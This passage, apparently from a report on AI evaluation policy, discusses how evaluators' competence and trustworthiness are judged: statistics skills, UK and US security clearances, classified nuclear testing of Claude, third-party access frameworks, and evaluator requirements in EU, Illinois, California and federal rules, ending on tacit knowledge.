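A written exam could test every calculation in this section. It could also ask candidates to choose between two study designs, or to find the mistake in a report that treats a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Examiners can agree on the answers to such questions.

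Software does much of the arithmetic. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, automates routines that are all decades old. Arawjo's program picks a method based on the type and amount of data. An exam that tested only formulas would therefore certify a skill that free software provides. Questions about faulty analyses would be more useful, because a program will often run on the wrong data without giving a warning.

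Evaluators need judgement when nobody has labelled the structure of the data. Luettgau and colleagues provide a flowchart for choosing a statistical method, and one of its questions is whether the data have a hierarchy. Anyone can learn to follow the chart, but answering that question for an unfamiliar test requires finding out how the test was written.

Even a statistician studying this problem can get it wrong. Qiu needed separate data for making predictions and for checking them, and first split the mathematics templates into two sets within each difficulty level. No template appeared in both sets, but templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and 28 to 37 of those questions ended up in both. Qiu noticed and split the data again by original question. The main prediction hardly changed, so no one could have found the mistake from the numbers alone.

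An evaluator also has to decide which wider set of tasks the questions represent and how small an effect would still matter. Both decisions depend on the threat model. An examiner could ask candidates to critique an unfamiliar design, but the marks might depend on who gave them. When pairs of expert reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though they used the same list of questions.

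## Security vetting and clearances for evaluators

Some of the information evaluators work with would help an attacker or a rival developer if it leaked, so governments and developers vet people before sharing it. Security vetting checks whether a person is trustworthy enough to handle sensitive information, and a clearance is the formal result. It does not measure competence, and a nuclear physicist can have every skill an evaluation requires and still not be allowed to see the threat model behind it. Vetting does have official levels and a settled procedure, which checks on an evaluator's competence mostly lack.

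### Which material requires a clearance

Governments decide who may see the information they classify. Most other sensitive material belongs to the developer or the evaluator's employer, who choose their own vetting checks, subject to any security conditions in EU or state law.

| Material | Why it is sensitive | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat information | It may reveal an attacker's plans or a government's sources | Government clearance |
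| US nuclear weapons data | It could help someone build a weapon | US Energy Department clearance |
| Hazardous test results | A transcript may contain working instructions | Employer's or developer's checks, unless a government classifies the results |
| Unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A thief could run the model without safeguards | Developer's checks and a contract |
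| Unpatched software vulnerabilities | Attackers could use them before a fix exists | Employer's checks and an agreement on disclosure, unless a government classifies them |

The United States classifies information at three levels, from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret, depending on how much harm a leak could do. According to the Department of Energy's *HQFMSP Chapter 3* (2020), a leak of Secret information could cause "serious damage" to national security, and a leak of Top Secret information could cause "grave damage".

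Nuclear weapons data also falls into a separate category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this category by subject, including the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, so information can fall into it regardless of who produces it. If a model worked out a correct weapon design from public physics, its answer might count as Restricted Data as soon as it was generated. The courts have never fully settled how the rule applies to information that private people produce. Evaluators without clearance also cannot grade such an answer, because the evidence they would need is classified.

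### Vetting in the United Kingdom

Under the UK government's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance, an applicant for security clearance needs a sponsor, usually the employer's personnel or security officer, who confirms that the role requires clearance. The employer first checks the applicant's identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. The sponsor then opens an application with United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the main government vetting service. The sponsor owns the clearance and must tell UKSV when the holder leaves or no longer needs it.

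Most evaluators who need a clearance need one of two levels. Security Check (SC) clearance allows frequent, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. According to the UK government's *National security vetting* guidance, the checks cover the applicant's full criminal record, credit history and any Security Service records, and include an interview only in exceptional cases.

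Developed Vetting (DV) allows frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. It adds a full review of the applicant's finances, a detailed interview, and further enquiries, including interviews with referees. The applicant's interview usually lasts about three hours and covers loyalty, honesty, family, past drug use, money, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies.

There is little official information on waiting times. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives UKSV's targets as 85% of SC cases finished within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. UKSV had fallen behind and started a recovery plan in January 2022. The plan ended in April 2024, and the service now meets all its targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), a written answer to Parliament.

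The government does not publish the figures behind that statement. When an MP asked what share of DV cases had finished within 95 days, the reply in the Cabinet Office's *Government Departments* (2025) gave no number. The Cabinet Office's *Defence* (2026) says that detailed figures could harm national security. In a Commons exchange recorded in Hansard's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), an MP said that people had lost job offers because of delays, and the minister replied that vetting was running within agreed timescales. Both could be right, because the target places no limit on how long the slowest 15% of cases can take.

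Some employers also make their own decision after UKSV has finished. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) states that the regulator aims to decide within a further 95 days, so a case that just met both UKSV's target and the regulator's would take more than six months.

### Clearances in the United States

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations for the US government. The Energy Department has its own clearances for Restricted Data, called Q and L, which correspond roughly to Top Secret and Secret.

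The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security* page describes an investigation into a person's "judgment, reliability, and honesty". Investigators may take fingerprints, search credit and other records, and interview people who know the applicant. They look at character, loyalty, education, and past homes and jobs.

Applicants for an Energy Department clearance must prove US citizenship, for example with a birth certificate or passport, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 generally requires citizenship for other clearances too. It lets agencies give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to classified information, but only for compelling reasons.

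The trade site ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's figures for contractors in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). The Energy Department figures, also from ClearanceJobs, are for the 2024 fiscal year and leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

| Clearance | What the figure measures | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, contractors | Average of all cases | 243 |
| Secret, contractors | Average of all cases | 197 |
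| Energy Department, Top Secret level | Average of the fastest 90%, by quarter | 144–174 |
| Energy Department, Secret level | Average of the fastest 90%, by quarter | 82–98 |

Leaving out the slowest cases makes reported clearance times much shorter. DCSA's 243 days include an average of 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. For the same quarter, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives only 60 days for the investigation, based on the fastest 90% of cases. If both figures covered the same people, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days. The groups differ somewhat because the lower figure isn't limited to contractors, but an evaluator planning a project should use the higher figure. Older figures need even more caution, because GAO, Congress's auditor, found that official clearance times for 2020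 to 2024 were often too low and traced some of the errors to a mistake in DCSA's calculations.

Many people can start work before their vetting ends. The council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted start after a preliminary decision, though this is based on incomplete data from agencies. A new evaluator could work on unclassified tasks in the meantime, but starting a job doesn't by itself give access to classified material.

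These waits are long compared with the pace of AI development. The UK institute published results for The Last Ones in May 2026 and for the much harder Zero Energy in December 2026, a gap shorter than the average wait for a Top Secret clearance. An organisation that needs cleared evaluators therefore has to start vetting them before it knows which model they will test.

### Sponsors for private evaluators

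A private evaluator usually needs a government sponsor to get its staff cleared. Under the UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021), a firm may sponsor its own staff only if it has a qualifying contract, such as one with the Ministry of Defence. It must also have at least 20 people with clearance, or expect to have them within three years. A small evaluator that needed clearance for only three biologists would not qualify, so its government customer would have to sponsor them.

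The Ministry of Defence (2026) told Parliament that companies usually don't need clearance to bid for a contract, and that its own project team starts the vetting if the contract requires it. In the United States, a company can't apply for its own clearance either. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it and show that the company needs access to classified information.

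Clearance sponsorship gives governments a say in who can check their work. A nonprofit that doubted an official finding about nuclear risk would need the government's help to see the classified evidence. If its contract with the government ended, its staff could lose their access.

### Nuclear tests of Claude

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began by red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

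Anthropic did not need to clear a whole team, because the model went to people who already had clearance and knew the subject. After a year of testing, the two sides began to develop safeguards together, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. NNSA shared information based on its red teaming, which helped the two sides build a classifier, a program that flags worrying nuclear conversations. Anthropic has since run the classifier on ordinary Claude traffic, so at least some of what the cleared experts learned could be used outside the secure environment.

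The tests took a long time, however. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and in November NNSA planned to keep testing it until February 2025. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that early data suggest the classifier works well, but this doesn't show how well NNSA's staff drew out the model's abilities. Outsiders can't check that, and expertise in nuclear weapons doesn't make someone good at elicitation.

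### Classified testing through CAISI

In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

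Experts from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security, so CAISI does not have to employ every specialist itself. For example, an agency with cleared chemists could lend one for a few weeks, which would be much faster than vetting a new recruit. NIST didn't say in its announcement how many of the 40 evaluations used classified information.

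### Vetting rules at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't require national security vetting for every job. According to its *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but Security Check (SC) clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten.

The rules are stricter for chemical and biological work. The AI Security Institute's summer 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, makes both SC and DV clearance conditions of employment. Applicants don't need a clearance when they apply, and the institute sponsors successful candidates. The job is open to applicants of any nationality, but an earlier advertisement for the same team, *Research Scientist*, described DV as "largely restricted to UK nationals" and accepted only people who could meet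 the DV criteria.

The residence rules also vary between the institute's pages. The 2026 biology advertisement gives about five years for SC, compared with two on the careers page. Another AI Security Institute advertisement gives about two years for SC and five for DV. Candidates from abroad may struggle to tell whether it's worth applying. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, also required DV eligibility for a post it advertised in June 2026.

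### The case against relying on clearances

None of these checks tests whether someone can evaluate a model. Vetting officers ask about debts and foreign travel. The UK institute assesses skill separately. Its biology candidates do a take-home exercise in their subject and then discuss it with one of the institute's experts. If a law or contract required only that evaluators be cleared, the team could be trustworthy but lack the skill to detect a dangerous capability.

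Vetting also reduces the already small number of qualified evaluators. Suppose 30 virologists in the world could judge whether a model's advice solves a particular laboratory problem. If ten of them live in the UK and half of those have been there for ten years, five could normally apply for DV, and some of those won't want the job or won't pass. A leading virologist who moved to London three years ago might have to wait another seven years to apply.

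Delays can also distort hiring. Within the US defence department, accepting someone's existing vetting when they move to a new organisation takes up to two days, while a new Top Secret clearance takes months. The UK institute's biology job advertisement lists an existing clearance as something strong candidates may have. An employer in a hurry has good reason to choose a cleared candidate over a more skilled one, which favours people who have already worked for the government or its contractors.

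Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Evaluators who use classified information can't publish reasoning that depends on it, so other researchers can't learn from any mistakes or check whether a reassuring result came from weak elicitation.

These drawbacks are real, but they don't show that governments should drop vetting. A government has to decide whom to trust with secrets, and uncleared people can't assess a threat known only from classified intelligence. The drawbacks are a stronger argument against requiring clearances for work that doesn't use classified information.

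### A narrower check for pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have a similar problem, and US law requires a more limited form of vetting for their staff. Under the federal select agent regulations, anyone with access to listed pathogens and toxins needs a security risk assessment by the FBI. The FBI checks for specific legal bars, such as certain criminal convictions, unlawful drug use and involvement in terrorism. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also judge whether workers are suitable before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

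Foreign scientists can pass this check. The main exception is nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. A foreign virologist in the US may therefore be approved to handle the Ebola virus but be ineligible for a clearance to read a classified report about it.

A similar check might suit evaluators who handle hazardous but unclassified results, because it would screen for known dangers without excluding most foreign experts. But it would protect transcripts less well than it protects pathogens, which a laboratory can keep in locked freezers with controlled entry, because an evaluator can copy a file in seconds or remember the important step.

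### RUSI's framework for outside access

Private evaluators work mostly with unclassified material, and the checks they face depend on the developer. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found no shared international standard for third-party access to models and proposed matching security measures to what an evaluator can see and do. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret, and leaves out testing by government regulators.

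The paper uses three levels of access from earlier research:

- **AL1** lets an evaluator ask questions and read the answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2** adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and may allow fine-tuning.
- **AL3** gives full access to the weights, internal workings and training data, along with the developer's detailed documents.

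Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access contributes to different security risks. Some of their ratings are:

| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Use for real-world harm | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
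| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Low | High |

Researchers found that every kind of access to a model carries some risk. Even someone who can only ask the model questions may be able to collect enough answers to train an imitation of it. The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. Stolen login details and access that stays open after the work ends make the other risks worse at every level of access.

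The ratings come from expert judgement, published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The low rating for harm from evaluation results seems doubtful for biological and chemical tests, because a transcript could contain dangerous instructions.

Vetting is a small part of the recommended measures. The recommendations include security screening of staff to prevent model theft and vetting of evaluators to prevent harmful use, but they don't specify what either should examine. Most of the other measures would be needed even if every evaluator were trustworthy. These include login details that expire automatically, logs of each session, rules for storing transcripts, and systems that prevent anyone from exporting the model weights.

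Two of the paper's examples show why. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 thieves used access tokens stolen from a chatbot supplier to take large amounts of data from its customers. Background checks on the legitimate users would not have stopped the thieves. Such checks are more useful against insiders, such as the former Google employee whom US prosecutors accuse of stealing AI trade secrets.

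### Working with fewer clearances

Tiered access lets a developer save its strictest checks for the evaluators who could do the most damage. Hurel and colleagues suggest tiers that depend on a person's clearance or on the scope of the evaluation, so evaluators could get access without a clearance. They cite OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers before giving them a model that refuses fewer requests. This vetting is faster than a clearance and more open to foreigners, but it also lets a developer choose who examines its product.

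Developers would need to consider the subject of the test as well as the level of access when setting the vetting tiers, because the three access levels measure how far an evaluator can see into a model, not how dangerous its answers are. Someone who can only question a model may still get hazardous biological instructions if the developer has removed its safeguards. Someone who reads the same model's internals to study how it does arithmetic may see nothing hazardous, though they could steal more.

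Remote access can keep evaluators from copying a model's weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an arrangement in which outsiders run their own analyses on a model under this restriction. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware, can help keep both the weights and the evaluator's data private. But evaluators still have to read the model's answers, so these measures don't stop a dishonest evaluator from misusing or leaking a hazardous transcript.

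Secure rooms offer more control over what people take away. Tlaie and Farrell thought that evaluation on the developer's premises was the best arrangement but not yet feasible. METR worked at OpenAI for six days in 2026, which shows that the arrangement can work at least for a short investigation. Evaluators in a secure room still need a clearance if the material is classified, and the isolation can weaken a test by cutting the model off from ordinary tools.

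For classified subjects, the most practical approach is to split the team. Uncleared engineers can build the scaffold, check the grader on harmless tasks and teach elicitation to the cleared staff, who then add the secret material and run the final test. This way, only a few people need clearances, and foreign engineers can contribute. The danger is that neither group may catch an error. If the model fails a classified task, the engineers can't read the transcript to find out why, and the cleared specialists may not recognise a broken tool. At least one of the cleared people therefore has to be good at elicitation, a skill that security interviews don't assess.

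## What laws and codes require of evaluators

Laws and codes adopted in 2025 and 2026 require evaluators to be competent as well as trustworthy. They describe competence in different words and assign different people to judge it. The EU's voluntary code has the most detail. Illinois covers competence in one sentence, and California has not yet written its criteria.

### Qualifications in the EU code

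The code requires every evaluation team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list three "indicative qualifications":

- A PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk.
- Having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is also peer-reviewed or widely used.
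- Three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

A person needs only one of the listed qualifications, and the word "indicative" suggests that someone with none could still qualify. This leaves room for a self-taught engineer, but it also makes the list a weak filter. A virologist with a doctorate meets it without ever having tested a model. Only the qualification about evaluation methods concerns evaluation itself, and someone who designed a good method in 2024 may not know how to elicit a 2026 model's full ability. The rule that teams must combine both kinds of knowledge is more useful, because a team with expertise only in virology would fail it.

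The code requires external evaluators to be "adequately qualified", which means meeting three requirements. They must have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must have appropriate information security protocols, though the code doesn't mention clearances. They must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see.

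A developer can check the security protocols and the confidentiality agreement from documents. Assessing expertise takes judgement, because the code doesn't specify how much is "significant" or how many evaluations make someone experienced. The developer may also rely on an external evaluator's own assurance that it has adequate staff.

The experience requirement makes it hard for new organisations to enter the field. A new biosecurity firm with excellent scientists can't show experience evaluating models until someone hires it, and a cautious developer won't want to be the first. The firm could build a record by testing models whose weights are public, or by working under an experienced evaluator.

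### When a developer finds nobody qualified

A developer that has signed the code can skip external evaluation if it looks for adequately qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the developer may still release the model, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

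This exception makes the definition of "adequately qualified" important. Suppose six organisations with the relevant biology expertise answer a call to test a model for biological risk. Three have evaluated a language model before, and one of those has tested a frontier model. If any model evaluation counts as experience, the developer has three candidates. If only frontier models count, it has one, and if that one is busy, the developer may release the model without any outside test. A stricter standard could therefore mean that outsiders test fewer models, but a looser one could let a developer meet its duty by hiring someone unlikely to find anything.

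The developer applies the definition first, and the code doesn't require anyone to approve its choice in advance. The developer reports its measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Office can disagree, but perhaps only after testing is over.

A 20-day call followed by the 20 business days of testing that the code suggests for most risks takes eight weeks, not counting contracts or security checks. A developer that starts looking a month before release will probably fail. The word "early" in the code should rule out such a late start, but the code doesn't say how early.

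An official list of competent evaluators would help with both problems. A developer could hardly claim that no evaluator was qualified when a listed organisation was available, and it couldn't meet its duty by using a weak evaluator that wasn't on the list. This is a strong practical argument for an accreditation scheme.

### The AI Office's workshop

In June 2026, the AI Office took a step towards defining "qualified" more clearly. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively scheduled for 15 July, on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be under the code. The workshop was meant to gather opinions for "the development of robust requirements", so the detailed requirements were still to come about a year after the code's publication.

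The Office also asked for its advisers to have experience with high-quality evaluations, a strong record of "AI governance thought leadership" such as prominent white papers, or both. A policy writer who had never run an evaluation could therefore help define what makes an evaluator qualified. Including policy writers makes some sense because the requirements have to work as law, but only people who have done evaluations are likely to know which credentials mean little in practice. However, established evaluators have an interest in requirements that they already meet and newcomers don't.

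### Experts whom the Commission appoints

The workshop did not cover experts who work for the Commission itself. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. Those experts must meet the criteria that Article 68(2) sets for the Commission's scientific panel: scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for choosing them.

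The regulation has much more detail on independence and security than on competence. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's security protocols before appointing them. Each call for applicants sets its own selection criteria, so the Commission can ask for different skills for cyber and biological evaluations. It can also keep a standing list of experts and choose from it without a further selection procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

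Experience could count against a candidate, because the Commission must consider an expert's earlier evaluations for it and recent contracts with providers when it judges independence. People who have tested frontier models have usually done so for a developer or a government, so the most experienced candidates may have the most ties to explain. The regulation doesn't exclude them, and if the Commission treated every past contract as disqualifying, it would have few skilled people left to appoint.

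A provider that objects to an expert can submit "reasoned observations" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if these observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" this. (The regulation cites paragraph 4 for such objections, but the right to object is in paragraph 5.) A provider could prove with a document that an expert holds shares in a rival. Proving incompetence would be far harder, because there is no accepted test of competence. But the high standard of proof also makes it hard for a provider to remove an unwelcome expert by disputing their CV.

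### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gives this date, and the Illinois Senate Democrats announced that he signed it on a Monday, which was the 6th. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the date as 7 July.

From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety requirements. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. According to Latham & Watkins, California and New York have no comparable audit requirement.

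This wording concerns the firm more than the people who do the work. An accounting firm that once hired two AI safety engineers could claim the necessary experience even if both had since left. Readers of the audit report might notice, because it must list everyone involved and describe their methods. But the Illinois General Assembly did not name a body to approve auditors in advance. The developer chooses its own auditor, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones.

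Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have long-established standards for financial audits, but frontier AI auditors have none as settled, so two honest auditors could examine the same developer quite differently.

### Auditing compliance and testing a model

An auditor under Illinois law checks compliance and doesn't test the model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test for biological uplift before each release, and to delay the release if the result exceeds a threshold. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, that senior staff saw the result, and that the release followed the rule. The audit is valuable because it can reveal that managers ignored an alarming result, which testing the model alone would not.

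However, the auditor could also find full compliance if the developer had tested a version of the model that refused half the questions. Auditors know how to trace a decision through company records, but they would need experience of evaluation to notice that the testers counted refusals as failures.

The Illinois Act treats third-party evaluators and auditors separately. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The competence requirement covers only the auditor. A developer could hire unskilled people to test its model, report their involvement accurately and still pass the audit, unless its own framework set a higher standard. A good auditor might raise the problem when assessing the developer's internal controls, but the Act doesn't clearly require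 this.

### Designation and registration in California

Developers don't have to use the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that California will designate under SB 813, but doing so may help them if they are sued over harm from an AI system. A court can treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

According to the text published by GovBuddy, the law also requires applicants to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the state check their claims. Asking for methods is better than asking only for a CV, because an official who understood elicitation could see whether an applicant planned to test a model with a single prompt and no tools. The agency must also consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", and it must write procedures for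 suspending an IVO whose conduct casts doubt on its competence.

The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the work well, and without them the criteria might be unrealistic. But their employers will gain some influence over who can officially assess their products.

SB 813 also blurs the difference between an auditor and an evaluator. It defines an IVO as a kind of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls needed to comply with state law. Yet an IVO is designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of a system or model, and doesn't have to do compliance audits. In its analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" who could judge whether a system went beyond minimum compliance.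 The agency will have to decide how much experience of testing models it expects IVOs to have. The criteria also refer to a model "in operation", so it is unclear how much tests before release count.

Some of the technology industry opposed the bill. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments in August 2026 that removed a proposed state commission and a duty to develop safety standards, but it still called a state framework for IVOs premature. The amendments arguably strengthened that objection, because the agency must now judge who is competent to assess AI systems without a state standard for what their assessments should establish.

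In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) agree that standards and institutions for establishing evaluators' competence don't yet exist, but they recommend starting to designate IVOs now and tightening the requirements in stages. At first, the designating body would check technical expertise, subject knowledge and documented quality management. It would add a requirement for validated methods as researchers develop them. Each designation would cover only a defined type of work, so a firm approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't automatically be approved to assess cyber capabilities.

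Limiting designations in this way seems clearly right, because a virologist's skills overlap so little with a network specialist's. Starting early is riskier. Developers will choose evaluators whether or not the state has a list, and even a rough check could exclude the least suitable. But an official designation based mainly on credentials might lead the public to trust a firm that nobody has seen do the work.

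A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must give the state specified information, pay a fee and follow rules on independence. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The official summary doesn't mention a test of skill, so clients will mainly be able to use the register to identify auditors and find out where to complain. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls needed for compliance with state law. If the register uses the same definition, someone who only tests models may not need to register.

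California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so the first Illinois audits may start before California has designated any IVOs. The Illinois Act also does not treat a California designation as proof of competence.

### Other states and Congress

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies take part voluntarily, and verification can help them in civil court cases. Officials could examine the work of five organisations closely, which would be much harder with a large register. But the pilot concerns AI systems more than frontier models, so its success wouldn't show that officials can recognise someone good at testing for weapons risks.

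Virginia has asked a commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence, which the state could revoke if an organisation's methods became obsolete. Few of the other texts address so directly how quickly evaluation skills go out of date. An organisation that was competent to run cyber tests with small token budgets in 2025 would need to show that it had since changed its approach.

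Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would require the largest developers to use IVOs. Under the draft Great American AI Act, IVOs licensed by CAISI would audit these developers every six months. Kalkar and colleagues report that nobody could sue these IVOs except for wilful misconduct. An IVO that missed a danger through lack of skill would be protected, so the quality of the work would depend heavily on how carefully CAISI granted and reviewed licences. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require assessments every six months, but the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs. The Act would also task CAISI with developing evaluation standards, which licensing officials could use to assess applicants.

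By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the major AI proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue alongside a federal system. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would have to judge evaluators' competence itself when hiring them.

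### Evaluators whom developers choose

In the meantime, developers choose most of their outside evaluators without an official list. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

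OpenAI (November 2026) then announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A developer may be a good judge of an evaluator's skill, since its engineers can see whether an outsider finds problems they missed. METR's investigation of the July attack gave OpenAI far more evidence of METR's skill than a list of degrees would have. But a developer can also prefer evaluators who share its assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, who often think about AI risk in similar ways. Evaluators and developers who share blind spots could work together for years without noticing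 them.

Published reports let other researchers check the evaluators' reasoning, but not easily what they overlooked. The rules already adopted in the EU, Illinois and California mostly ask for evidence about an evaluator's background, security and planned methods:

| Instrument | Words used for competence | Who decides | Evidence asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, evaluation teams | "Technical expertise" and "relevant domain knowledge" | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | Indicators such as a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' relevant work |
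| EU code, external evaluators | "Adequately qualified" | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | Expertise in the risk, experience of model evaluations, security protocols and any necessary confidentiality agreement |
| EU AI Act and Regulation 2026/1755 | Scientific or technical expertise in AI | The European Commission | Whatever the call for experts specifies, a declaration of interests and security protocols |
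| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence" | The developer; the Attorney General enforces the Act | Experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
| California SB 813 | "Demonstrated expertise" | The Government Operations Agency | Qualifications, proposed methods and supporting documents, with detailed criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No skill requirement in the official summary | The Government Operations Agency, which keeps the register | Specified information and a fee |

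## Why these skills are hard to examine

An exam would measure evaluators' skills more directly than credentials and experience do, the criteria that laws and codes mostly use. Statistics is fairly easy to examine, but other parts of the work are harder to test because skilled evaluators can't fully explain some of what they do, and evaluation methods can change within months.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

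Polanyi (1962) argued in *Tacit Knowing* that there are things "we know but cannot tell". He gave the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without knowing how. A study of their movements might identify some of the muscular acts involved, but a learner who practised each act separately would still have to learn to combine them. Intellectual skills can be similar. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until they had learnt to apply it at the bedside.

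The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem in physics laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, and other laboratories tried to build their own. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had been joined by one of its staff. Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

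Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives one reason for such failures. Builders who had seen a working laser made a frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, while those who had only the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The longer lead this required stopped the laser from working.

Not all of this was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. One of the Canadian scientists admitted that published articles never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work. Once people know that the length of the lead matters, they can write it down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) distinguishes five kinds of knowledge: tricks that people hide, details they don't think to mention, things they can show but not describe, habits whose importance they haven't noticed, and abilities they may never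 be able to explain, such as forming sentences in their native language. Only the last kind would always be impossible to test in a written exam. Much of the rest becomes explicit as a field matures, but model evaluation is still young.

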